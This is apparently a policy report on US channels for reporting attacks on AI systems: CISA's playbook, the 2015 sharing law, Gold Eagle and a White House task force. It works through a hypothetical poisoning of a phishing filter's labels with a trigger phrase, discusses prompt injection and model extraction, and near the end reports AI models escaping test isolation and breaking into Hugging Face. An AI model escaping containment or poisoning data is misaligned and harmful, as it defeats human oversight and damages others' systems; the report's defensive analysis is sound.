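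ShadowRay shows why both arrangements are useful. The institute's method works best when the supplier accepts that a flaw exists, and Anyscale did not. An exchange like MITRE's, had it existed in 2023, could have warned other Ray users that attacks were under way even if Anyscale disputed the flaw, but it could not have changed Ray's default settings. A company attacked through someone else's software therefore has good reason to report the attack to both the institute and the exchange.

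## CISA's reporting playbook and the law that protects companies that share

Victims who report an attack to MITRE's exchange can stay anonymous, but only the exchange's members get the warning. The government can reach far more organisations. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems to CISA and what the agency does with the reports. Companies that take part rely on the 2015 sharing law to protect them from lawsuits and other consequences. Congress wrote that law with ordinary networks in mind and has let it lapse more than once since September 2025.

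### How two exercises fed into the playbook

CISA developed the playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its group for planning and sharing information with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The group held tabletop exercises in June and September 2024, in which participants talked through an invented attack without touching live systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aims included learning how companies would handle a multi-stage AI incident and what they and the government would need to tell each other. In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the playbook.

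An exercise like this can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, or that a company's lawyers won't let its engineers share anything. It tests detection poorly because the organisers tell the players that something has gone wrong. CISA does not list what it changed after the second exercise, so outsiders can't judge how much the exercise improved the draft.

The playbook is voluntary and covers only security, not fairness, ethics, or risks to life, health, property or the environment. For example, if someone poisons a model that reads heart scans, the hospital can report the tampering to CISA under the playbook, but it has to deal with the danger to patients through its other procedures.

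### What companies share and how they mark it

CISA wants JCDC members to share information "early and often", before they are sure what it means. The information includes suspicious activity, trends, assessments, and reports they are about to publish. A company that notices a burst of odd new accounts from one reseller could mention it without waiting to prove that anyone is copying its model.

After an attack, or when it finds a flaw, a member can email CISA its answers to a checklist of nearly 60 items under nine headings. If it uses the agency's encrypted web form instead, it should email its JCDC contact to say so. Companies outside the group can write to the same email address. CISA accepts incomplete reports.

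Senders control onward use with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams use around the world:

- RED: only for the people who receive it directly
- AMBER+STRICT: for those in the recipient's organisation who need to know
- AMBER: also for the organisation's clients who need to know
- GREEN: for the recipient's wider community, but not for the public
- CLEAR: no limit

A sender can give parts of a report different labels, such as RED for its customers' names and GREEN for the attacker's network address. Marking the whole report RED would be safest for the sender, but CISA could not use it to warn anyone else.

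When a report arrives, CISA sorts it by urgency, checks the information, combines it with other reports, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then notify other victims, share ways of detecting the attack, publish an advisory or work with partners to disrupt the attacker's servers. The playbook sets no deadline for any of these steps.

### A report on tampered training data

Suppose the company that sells a phishing filter to 500 firms checks its training data once a month against a signed list of hashes. On March 20 the label file no longer matches its hash. Someone has changed 2,000 of its 2 million labels from "phishing" to "harmless", and all 2,000 messages contain the phrase "invoice portal update". The company trained version 7.2 of the filter on this file and deployed it on March 9. The table shows how the company might complete the checklist.

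| Heading | What the company writes | Ordinary or peculiar to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Confirmed incident, found in our own systems; no CVE number | Ordinary |
| Detection | Failed hash check on March 20; login on March 3 with a contractor's stolen password; network address, times and both hashes attached | Ordinary |
| System and network weaknesses | The data store required no second login step | Ordinary |
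| Affected AI artifacts and systems | Filter version 7.2, a text classifier that we adapted from a public language model; tampering took place before training | Peculiar to AI |
| Affected users | 41 firms had installed version 7.2; number of missed phishing messages unknown; the filter can release mail from quarantine | Mostly ordinary, but the list of outside systems that the model could reach is peculiar to AI |
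| Broader impacts | No sign that the intruder reached other systems; one customer is a power company; we collected the data ourselves | Mostly ordinary, apart from the origin of the data |
| Mitigations | Account closed, labels restored, customers moved back to version 7.1 | Ordinary, except for withdrawing a model |
| Attribution | Attacker unknown; use of a valid account, followed by poisoning of training data | Mixed |
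| Technical data | Version 7.2 passes 96% of phishing messages that contain the phrase and 4% of others; sample messages attached | Peculiar to AI in this case |

The first three answers would look much the same in a report about a stolen payroll file. By a rough count, only a dozen of the checklist's items are specific to AI. They include the model's version and design, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happened, and any agents or outside platforms involved. A company can list the attack techniques under attribution, using their codes from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

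The checklist fits poisoning less well than prompt injection. It has an item for a malicious prompt and the model's response, but none for the number of altered training examples, their old and new labels, or the trigger. A careful company will add these under technical data. The checklist also has no item for how the company ruled out honest mistakes. Here, the record of a login with a stolen password rules them out. Without that record, the company would have only 2,000 strange labels and would have to mark the report as unconfirmed.

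The ordinary details are also the easiest for others to use. Any company can search its logs for the attacker's network address within minutes, but the trigger phrase will help only firms that the same attacker has targeted with it. If the tampered file had come from a public collection, the most valuable details would instead be the collection's name and the hash of the bad version, because every company that had trained on it could check its own copy.

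### What the 2015 law protects

The company's lawyers may still object to sending the report. A contractor might sue over the release of their login records, a journalist might request the report from CISA, and a regulator might use it as evidence. The 2015 sharing law addresses all three risks if the information qualifies as a threat indicator or a defensive measure.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, suspicious probing of a system, the harm an incident caused, and any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat that the law does not forbid disclosing. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a script that finds the relabelled messages. The law therefore covers sharing detectors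 as well as descriptions of attacks. The definition excludes measures that damage other people's systems or break into them without consent, so a company could not use it to justify deleting its stolen model from a thief's computer.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets companies share both kinds of information with each other and with the government, whatever other laws say. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law, which would otherwise make competitors wary of it. For example, if one group is copying the models of three AI developers, the developers could tell each other what the suspicious queries look like. The exemption does not cover boycotts or exchanging customer lists, so an agreement among the three to refuse a named customer would be riskier.

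The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the law. The protection covers only sharing and receiving. A customer who lost money because version 7.2 of the filter let a phishing message through could still sue.

Companies that share indicators with the government are protected from lawsuits only if they use the process run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automatic connection. Exceptions cover follow-up conversations about an indicator that the company has already shared, and reports to a company's own regulator. The president may set up a second channel at another agency, but the U.S. Code rules out the Defense Department and specifically the NSA. A company that first reports an attack to the NSA's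 AI security centre may therefore lack this protection.

If someone requests shared indicators under a federal, state or local disclosure law, government agencies must withhold them. Sharing an indicator does not waive a company's trade secret protection or legal privilege. Agencies may not use the information to regulate or punish the company's lawful activities, though it may inform new cybersecurity rules. They may use it to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets, so prosecutors could use a report about a stolen model against the thief.

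Companies don't have to share anything, and sharing doesn't entitle them to information in return. A company that receives an indicator must respect any lawful limits the sender placed on it, which arguably gives Traffic Light labels some legal force.

### Removing personal data

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is personal information about a specific individual or identifies one, unless that information is directly related to the threat. The company can do this by hand or with software configured for the purpose.

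The 2,000 altered messages are real emails that contain names, addresses and account numbers. The company can share the address an attacker used to send a phishing message, because it is directly related to the threat, but normally has to remove the recipient's name. If the attacker's trigger were the name of a real finance director, chosen so that forged messages from that person would get through, the law would allow the company to share the name because it would be essential to the warning.

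The duty to remove personal data covers only what the company knows is personal when it shares. If it doesn't realise that an eight-digit number identifies a patient, it can leave the number in without breaking this rule. Congress made sharing quicker by not requiring certainty, but this puts people at risk when the sender fails to recognise their data. That is more likely with training data than with a list of network addresses, because free text can identify someone without naming them. A firm could reduce the risk by sending the hashes, the trigger and a few rewritten examples instead of the original messages.

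### Do attacks on AI fit the definitions?

According to the playbook, the law covers information about AI only if it qualifies as a threat indicator or defensive measure. That depends largely on what counts as a cybersecurity threat. The law defines such a threat as using a computer system in a way that may lead to an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" that system or its data, for instance by exposing secrets, altering records or putting the system out of service. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service or licence.

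**Poisoned data.** The phishing filter case easily fits the law's definitions, because an intruder used a stolen password to change stored information. The trigger phrase also counts as a way of defeating a security control, because the filter is a security control. A hospital would have to describe the trigger in its heart-scan model, which is not a security control, as another attribute of the threat. The rest of the data set probably doesn't qualify in either case, because nobody needs the untouched records, such as the filter's 1,998,000 other messages, to understand the attack.

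Poisoning without a break-in is harder to classify. An attacker who buys a web domain on a training list is free to change its pages. The developer could still argue that the attacker made an unauthorised effort to corrupt its model. That argument is weaker against artists who use a program called Nightshade to alter their own pictures so that models trained on them misbehave. An artist who publishes altered work on a personal website might well have First Amendment protection, and a company that reported the site as a threat could fall outside the law's protection.

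**Malicious prompts.** A hidden command that makes an email assistant forward a contract to a stranger threatens the confidentiality of stored information. The command's text should qualify as an indicator because it describes how to exploit a vulnerability. The statute defines that term broadly enough to include a model's tendency to follow instructions in the emails it processes. The list of indicators also includes methods of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker, but Congress was probably thinking of human users rather than software agents.

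The case is different when a user talks a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer, because nobody else's data leaks and the user may have broken only the terms of a consumer account, which the statute excludes from its definition of a threat. The exclusion wouldn't apply to the same prompt typed into a business account, but the developer would still have to show that the prompt threatened the system's security or information. A chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests may not even count as a "security control", since that term refers to protecting systems and information, not to preventing misuse of the answers.

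**Copied models.** Stealing a model file is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. Extracting a model through queries is the hardest case, because the customer has an account, pays for each answer and receives only what the company chose to send. The exclusion applies if the company's only complaint is that a consumer account broke its terms. It doesn't apply to a business contract, and the developer could argue that thousands of strange queries are an unauthorised effort to obtain its confidential parameters. That argument is stronger against someone who recovers the actual parameters than against someone who trains a rival model on the answers (distillation).

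Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the law would "absolutely" benefit from new definitions for things like distillation attacks. He is probably right on both points. A company whose information falls outside the definitions may still share it if no other law forbids that, but the law won't protect the company from lawsuits. This protection is especially important for distillation reports, because a customer wrongly accused of copying has a good reason to sue.

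The Justice Department and Homeland Security could remove some of the uncertainty without an act of Congress. The law requires them to publish guidance on what qualifies. DOJ and DHS's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) notes that the departments added examples to the guidance in 2020. They could add a poisoned data set, an injected prompt and a pattern of extraction queries in the same way. A company's lawyers could then rely on the examples, although courts would not have to follow them.

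### A year of lapses and short extensions

Congress wrote the sharing law to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before the government shut down. The bill that reopened the government in November revived the law until January 30, 2026. The law lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to the end of September. The next stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

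On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap bill that would keep the government open until March 19, 2027, and extend the sharing law. Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* that the Senate was still arguing over a larger year-end package. Unless Congress acts, the law will lapse again at midnight on December 11.

If the law lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but reports shared during the lapse are protected only if Congress restores the protection retroactively. A lawyer deciding whether to release a report during a lapse has to guess whether Congress will do that.

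Lapses in the law seem to have done less damage than critics feared. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. The companies in his alliance already have contracts, staff and habits for exchanging information, but many AI developers do not. Uncertainty about the law could therefore hold back reports of attacks on AI even if other sharing barely changes.

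### The request for ten years and Rand Paul's objection

On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees to put a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defence bill. They included the Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable, and aviation, telecommunications and technology groups (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks and utilities also wanted the law's protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

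The groups argued that AI has made the need more urgent because advanced systems can find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders have little time between the discovery of a weakness and its use. The criminal testing operation that GAO described supports this. Its agents searched security research for new attack techniques, matched them to known frameworks, tried them out and reported the results. But this argument concerns attacks made with AI. The letter is much weaker evidence that companies need the law to report attacks on AI systems, and Daniel's experience casts some doubt on its claim that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty.

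The ten-year extension was in the House version of the defence bill but not the Senate version. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long renewal only if it comes with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to how the agency CISA dealt with those companies under President Biden, including over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech and said the work had already ended.

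Government pressure on platforms raises a serious constitutional question, but it has little to do with threat indicators, and the sharing law already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency with the same initials. More likely, Paul is using the renewal as leverage, since an amendment that might fail on its own has a better chance when attached to a law that so many people want renewed. The Trump administration shares his complaint about the agency's past work but still wants Congress to extend the law without conditions.

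Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to renew the law through fiscal year 2035. One would leave it unchanged, while the other would also have renamed it and covered the 2025 lapse retroactively. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal through 2035 with selected changes, but the full House has not voted on it. Daniel prefers a shorter renewal of the present text, to give Congress time to add definitions for AI. This would be a sensible compromise, because a ten-year renewal without changes would leave the doubts about distillation unresolved until 2035.

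Paul will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan, who is expected to replace him, co-sponsored Peters's bill for a plain ten-year renewal, so such a renewal is more likely in 2027 than it was in 2026.

### What GAO's experts recommended

The November 2026 GAO report adds some support to the case for renewal. GAO reviewed the literature, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts complained of poor data sharing and fragmented regulation. The report lists 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information, harmonising security requirements and closing gaps in privacy protection, but GAO does not present them as recommendations.

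The experts wanted Congress to renew the 2015 law for the long term. GAO does not mention that the law had already lapsed twice, as Bureaucracy Times reports in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). GAO's findings rest on expert opinion rather than a count of attacks that sharing prevented, and most of them concern defenders who use AI to protect ordinary systems. A security team can have too little data for its AI tools even if every victim of model theft reports promptly, so GAO's report doesn't show how much the playbook could help.

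### The advisory council and the use of the playbook

The sharing law protects indicators and defensive measures, but much of what companies discuss with officials is neither. For example, a meeting about which suppliers of training data an industry depends on might not cover any particular threat. Groups that advise the federal government must normally hold open meetings and publish their records. From 2006, companies and officials could discuss weaknesses in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which Homeland Security had exempted from the open-meeting rules.

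Homeland Security ended the council in March 2025, two months after CISA published the playbook. By early 2026 the department was preparing a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR). In the meantime, companies could still send threat indicators under the 2015 law while it was in force, but they had less assurance about the broader conversations that help companies and the government understand a new kind of attack.

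There are no public figures for how many companies have used the playbook, how many reports concerned AI systems, or how quickly CISA responded. There is also no published case of a report under the playbook stopping an attack on another company's model. Some successes may be confidential, since CISA removes the names of those who report. But the agency could publish yearly totals without identifying anyone, which would give companies some idea of what their reports achieve.

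CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was issuing fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts in staff and money. The playbook requires skilled people at nearly every step. A report on poisoned data takes more effort to handle than a list of hostile network addresses, which software can check and pass on automatically. An analyst has to work out whether the data's labels are malicious or merely wrong, which other models might contain the same data, and how much detail CISA can release without exposing the victim.

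The staff losses also give companies less reason to report. Companies that report give up time and some privacy, mainly in the hope of getting useful warnings from others. The law doesn't entitle them to any, and CISA now has fewer people to write them. The planned AI-ISAC and a White House task force may take on some of this work, but they will need the same kinds of analysts.

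## The planned AI sharing centre and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The Trump administration has planned two central bodies to pass security information between AI companies, other industries and the government. In July 2025 it proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC), which has apparently not opened. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. It deals mainly with flaws that people use AI to find, in any kind of software, and covers only some attacks on AI systems.

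| | AI-ISAC | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 |
| Agencies in charge | Homeland Security, with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department |
| Main subject | Threats involving AI | Software flaws found with AI |
| What companies would send | Warnings and threat indicators | Reports of flaws |
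| State in late 2026 | No sign that it has opened | Taking reports since July |

### The AI-ISAC in the AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025, called for an AI-ISAC to help critical infrastructure sectors share "AI-security threat information and intelligence", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The plan also asked federal agencies to tell companies, where appropriate, about AI flaws the agencies already knew of. Agencies could start on this before the new centre existed, because they would use existing channels for reporting software flaws.

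The plan's phrase "AI-security threat information" could mean attacks on AI or attacks made with it. Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help agencies warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, malware that acts on its own and vulnerabilities in AI models, but only the last of these concerns attacks on AI. Banks and utilities receive phishing emails every day and have probably never found a poisoned data set, so a centre that prioritised the threats its members see most often might spend little time on data poisoning.

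In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then a senior cybersecurity official at CISA and later its acting director, said agencies were still reviewing a draft memo on how to set up the centre. Several options remained open, and he had no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not later feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September guide to federal, state and private schemes for sharing flaws found with AI, does not mention the AI-ISAC.

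### The argument over a separate centre

Existing ISACs each serve an industry, such as banking or health care. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a single technology, on the grounds that every industry now uses AI. For example, a bank, a hospital and a power company might run assistants based on the same language model, and one hidden command might work on all three. Each victim would tell its own industry's centre, which would see only an isolated case. The model's developer, who is best placed to retrain it, may belong to none of those centres. An AI-ISAC could connect the three reports and show them to the developer.

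In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, replies that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate centre for phishing or malware. An ISAC's job is to look at all threats together and tell members which ones matter most. The IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, and the industry centres exchange information through a national council. The IT-ISAC adds that if the government has intelligence about AI-driven threats, "there is nothing that prevents them from sharing this today".

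That last point is hard to dispute, because a new centre would not give agencies any intelligence they lack now. But the IT-ISAC writes about AI mostly as something attackers use. The comparison with phishing suits attacks made with AI, which ordinary security analysts can usually recognise, better than it suits poisoning. An industry centre for banks or hospitals may have nobody who can judge whether 2,000 strange labels are an attack or a mistake. The IT-ISAC also has a stake in the answer because a new centre would compete with it for members. An AI group inside the IT-ISAC, open to questions from other industries' centres, might be enough if the large AI developers were willing to join.

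A new forum could also make the AI-ISAC less urgent. In July 2026 Homeland Security introduced ANCHOR-CI to replace the advisory council it had ended the year before. Andersen had said the new framework would let CISA form working groups on particular topics and include operators who had no clear place in the old one. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop it was still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI would be an improvement. He expects the government to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure, which would probably give them a more regular place in such groups.

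### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

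- coordinating scans for software flaws, so that organisations don't get in each other's way or search the same code twice
- finding flaws and checking that they are real
- deciding which flaws need fixing first, and helping to distribute the patches

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days late, and said the clearinghouse was already taking in reports. It also said Gold Eagle relies on the government's existing powers and resources, which suggests it came with little or no new money. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as part of the Treasury, with support from the other departments. The choice of the Treasury makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws.

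The order also directed CISA to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. These organisations seldom have staff who can search their software for flaws. The order also required the budget office to check whether existing grants could help pay for AI that detects vulnerabilities.

### A flaw's route from discovery to patch

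Reports reach Gold Eagle through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a reporting platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute operates. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle works inside VINCE and speeds up the initial sorting of reports. The public descriptions are incomplete, but the process should run roughly as follows.

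1. A bank uses an AI model to examine an open-source program that opens email attachments. The model finds that a malformed attachment can make the program run an attacker's code.
2. The bank submits a report to VINCE with the program's version and a sample attachment.
3. Gold Eagle's software compares the report with others and merges duplicates. Dozens of organisations may have pointed similar models at the same program.
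4. Gold Eagle validates the flaw, perhaps by opening the sample in an isolated copy of the program.
5. Software ranks the flaw by urgency and passes it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the institute's team for handling disclosures.
6. The team's analysts contact the program's maintainers in private and agree with them when to publish.
7. The maintainers write and test a patch.
8. The clearinghouse alerts government agencies, critical infrastructure operators and companies that build the program into their own products. A hospital that can't update immediately might block that type of attachment in the meantime.

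Gold Eagle has most control over sorting, validating and ranking vulnerabilities. It coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. Software maintainers may be volunteers with other jobs, and each hospital or utility installs patches on its own schedule.

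Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and exploit it before users update. According to an August 2026 article in Cybersecurity Dive, hackers with AI can now turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security company Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after the attacks. If Gold Eagle cut validation from a week to an hour but hospitals still took a month to update, they would be exposed for about a month instead of about five weeks.

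### Which attacks on AI fit the clearinghouse

An AI system is partly ordinary software, and Gold Eagle can handle flaws in that part. It would have suited two flaws from earlier cases, the missing login that attackers exploited in Ray and the weakness in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that let a tampered model file run code. But because the clearinghouse is voluntary, it could not have made Ray's maintainer add a login.

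The order refers only to "software vulnerabilities" and their patches. The table applies that wording to five cases.

| What someone finds | Suited to Gold Eagle? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model server that runs commands from strangers | Yes | A patch can add a login |
| An email assistant that obeys hidden commands | Partly | A patch can limit what the assistant may do, but the model may still follow the commands |
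| A trojan in a downloaded model | Probably not | The owner has to discard or repair the model |
| Altered labels in a training set | No | The data need correcting and the model needs retraining |
| A customer copying a model through queries | No | The service works as designed, and the customer is misusing it |

Wiley's guide also advises companies to report an active incident through existing channels. The phishing filter company that found 2,000 altered labels would therefore report the intrusion to CISA under the agency's playbook. If the intruder had used an unknown flaw in the data store's software, the company could also report that flaw to Gold Eagle.

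Gold Eagle may still help AI developers more than its subject suggests, because attackers who steal or replace model files usually start with an ordinary break-in. But it doesn't help anyone recognise a trojan or a poisoned data set.

### Experts' doubts and the official answer

A month after the launch, most security experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive doubted that the clearinghouse could coordinate scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought the government might at least coordinate its own agencies' scans.

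Moussouris and Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, disagreed about the value of validating reports. Moussouris wanted a body to check them before they reach overworked maintainers. Lorenc thought this concern was a bit out of date because users of Mythos and similar models had become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones. He thought it would be more useful to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can help a maintainer with 50 open reports choose which to fix first.

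Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts, and that reports could wait for weeks or months. Some invented figures show how quickly a queue could build up even if Gold Eagle's software works perfectly:

- Reports in a week: 5,000
- Left after merging duplicates: 2,000
- Left after rejecting false reports: 1,000
- Cases that 20 analysts can handle, at ten each: 200
- Added to the queue: 1,000 − 200 = 800

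After 13 weeks, 10,400 real flaws would be waiting. The ranking would then matter most, because a person might not get to the flaw ranked 201st that week. At a security conference in August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization", which amounts to accepting that some flaws will not be dealt with.

The queue would also be worth stealing, because an intruder could collect thousands of unpatched flaws from one database instead of attacking a thousand projects one by one. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that a cyber incident hit the systems of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury, in November 2026. There is no reported connection with Gold Eagle, and Carnegie Mellon runs the reporting platform, but the incident won't make companies more willing to trust a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads.

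Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, made the sharpest objection, which was that the clearinghouse shouldn't exist. He said that private companies were already doing the work well, that Congress had given the coordinating role to CISA, and that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry. Private projects include IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Chainguard's Athena. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell software security, so they have some interest in keeping the field private. But Lorenc hoped to cooperate with the government, and Stamos wanted a stronger public agency.

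CISA has answered some of these doubts. It said in an August 14 fact sheet that it helps run Gold Eagle, so the Treasury can draw on CISA's experience and contacts. It has also said that the clearinghouse supplements private efforts and doesn't replace them. These statements should calm fears of a takeover, but they don't provide more analysts.

Companies also worry about the legal risk of reporting. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws to Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that firms would hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet. The 2015 sharing law gives some protection while it remains in force. Wiley suggests that the government could add more protection through the contract terms for participants,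 which would be quicker than waiting for Congress.

Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have since published a baseline or a count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has validated or helped to fix. Useful figures would include the typical time from report to patch and the share of affected systems that installed the patch within a month. The government could publish both without naming a company or describing an unpatched flaw.

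### Agencies get the models first

In most of the earlier cases, an agency developed a tool or learned of a threat and passed it to companies. Executive Order 14409 also arranges for AI companies to supply agencies with models that can find flaws and strengthen defences. Such a model is valuable to a defender only until attackers have something similar.

The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyber operations. Developers can ask about a model they are still building. If a model qualifies, its developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. During that time, agencies could use the model to look for holes in government networks, and could report flaws in widely used software so that maintainers could start patching them.

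The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. A bank on the list could test its systems with the new model while its competitors waited. The order states two aims for the selection, secure innovation and stronger critical infrastructure, but no detailed criteria. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company left off the list could not use the order to challenge the decision. Unless the government publishes its reasons, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is on the list because its failure would harm the most people, which would be easy to defend, or because it has good connections.

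The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement for new models. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from heise online, nevertheless describes the developers as "voluntold", or appointed as volunteers. There is some truth in the joke, since a developer that hopes to sell to the government has an obvious reason to agree. The secret test adds to the pressure, because a developer can't easily work out the result and has to ask the NSA.

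The order requires suitable protection for the developer's secrets during the 30 days, but doesn't specify what agencies must do with the flaws they find. The NSA could report a flaw for patching or keep it for breaking into foreign systems. A rule that sends flaws found through early access to Gold Eagle by default, and requires someone outside the NSA to approve exceptions, would settle much of this uncertainty.

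Early access also does little by itself to detect attacks on AI. The classified test measures how dangerous a model is to other systems, and a model could score highly while containing a trojan or obeying hidden commands. Agencies could also use the month to look for such weaknesses, and a developer would probably welcome the results before release.

Companies also supply the government with intelligence. SC Media reported in July that Anthropic was likely to take part in Gold Eagle and had agreed to give officials advance access to threat intelligence. An AI developer can see when customers use its models to write malware or plan a break-in, activity that neither CISA nor the victims can normally observe.

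### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI's security risks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The members adopted a charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending about February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the members asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

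The task force took up reporting because AI companies had been slow to disclose accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped isolation during security tests and broke into Hugging Face, which stores and distributes AI models. The intruder reached some of Hugging Face's internal data sets and the credentials for some of its services, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The intrusion was thus an attack on machine learning infrastructure carried out by AI. Other companies disclosed similar escapes, often weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had discovered them.

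*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and other problems at AI developers. The planned system would therefore cover more attacks on AI than Gold Eagle does. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that did not report a problem.

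On November 12 the members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael described progress on national standards for what developers report. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions options under discussion but no decision. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, since a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. A rule that covered only AI-powered attacks would leave many victims unsure whether to report, and it would miss a data set that an attacker had poisoned by hand.

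CISA has had no visible part in this work. Geller noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that it was "nowhere to be seen" at the start. In November, experts told Geller for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that the task force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA. One of the task force's three subcommittees is supposed to coordinate with those operators, which is a large part of what CISA does.

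CISA may have been left out partly because it is weak. Michael Daniel, who wants Congress to add AI definitions to the sharing law, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape AI policy. But leaving CISA out is a poor remedy, because the task force would have to build contacts that CISA already has. The arrangements could still change before February, since the White House said in late November that it was reorganising its cyber operations and policy after a change of leadership.

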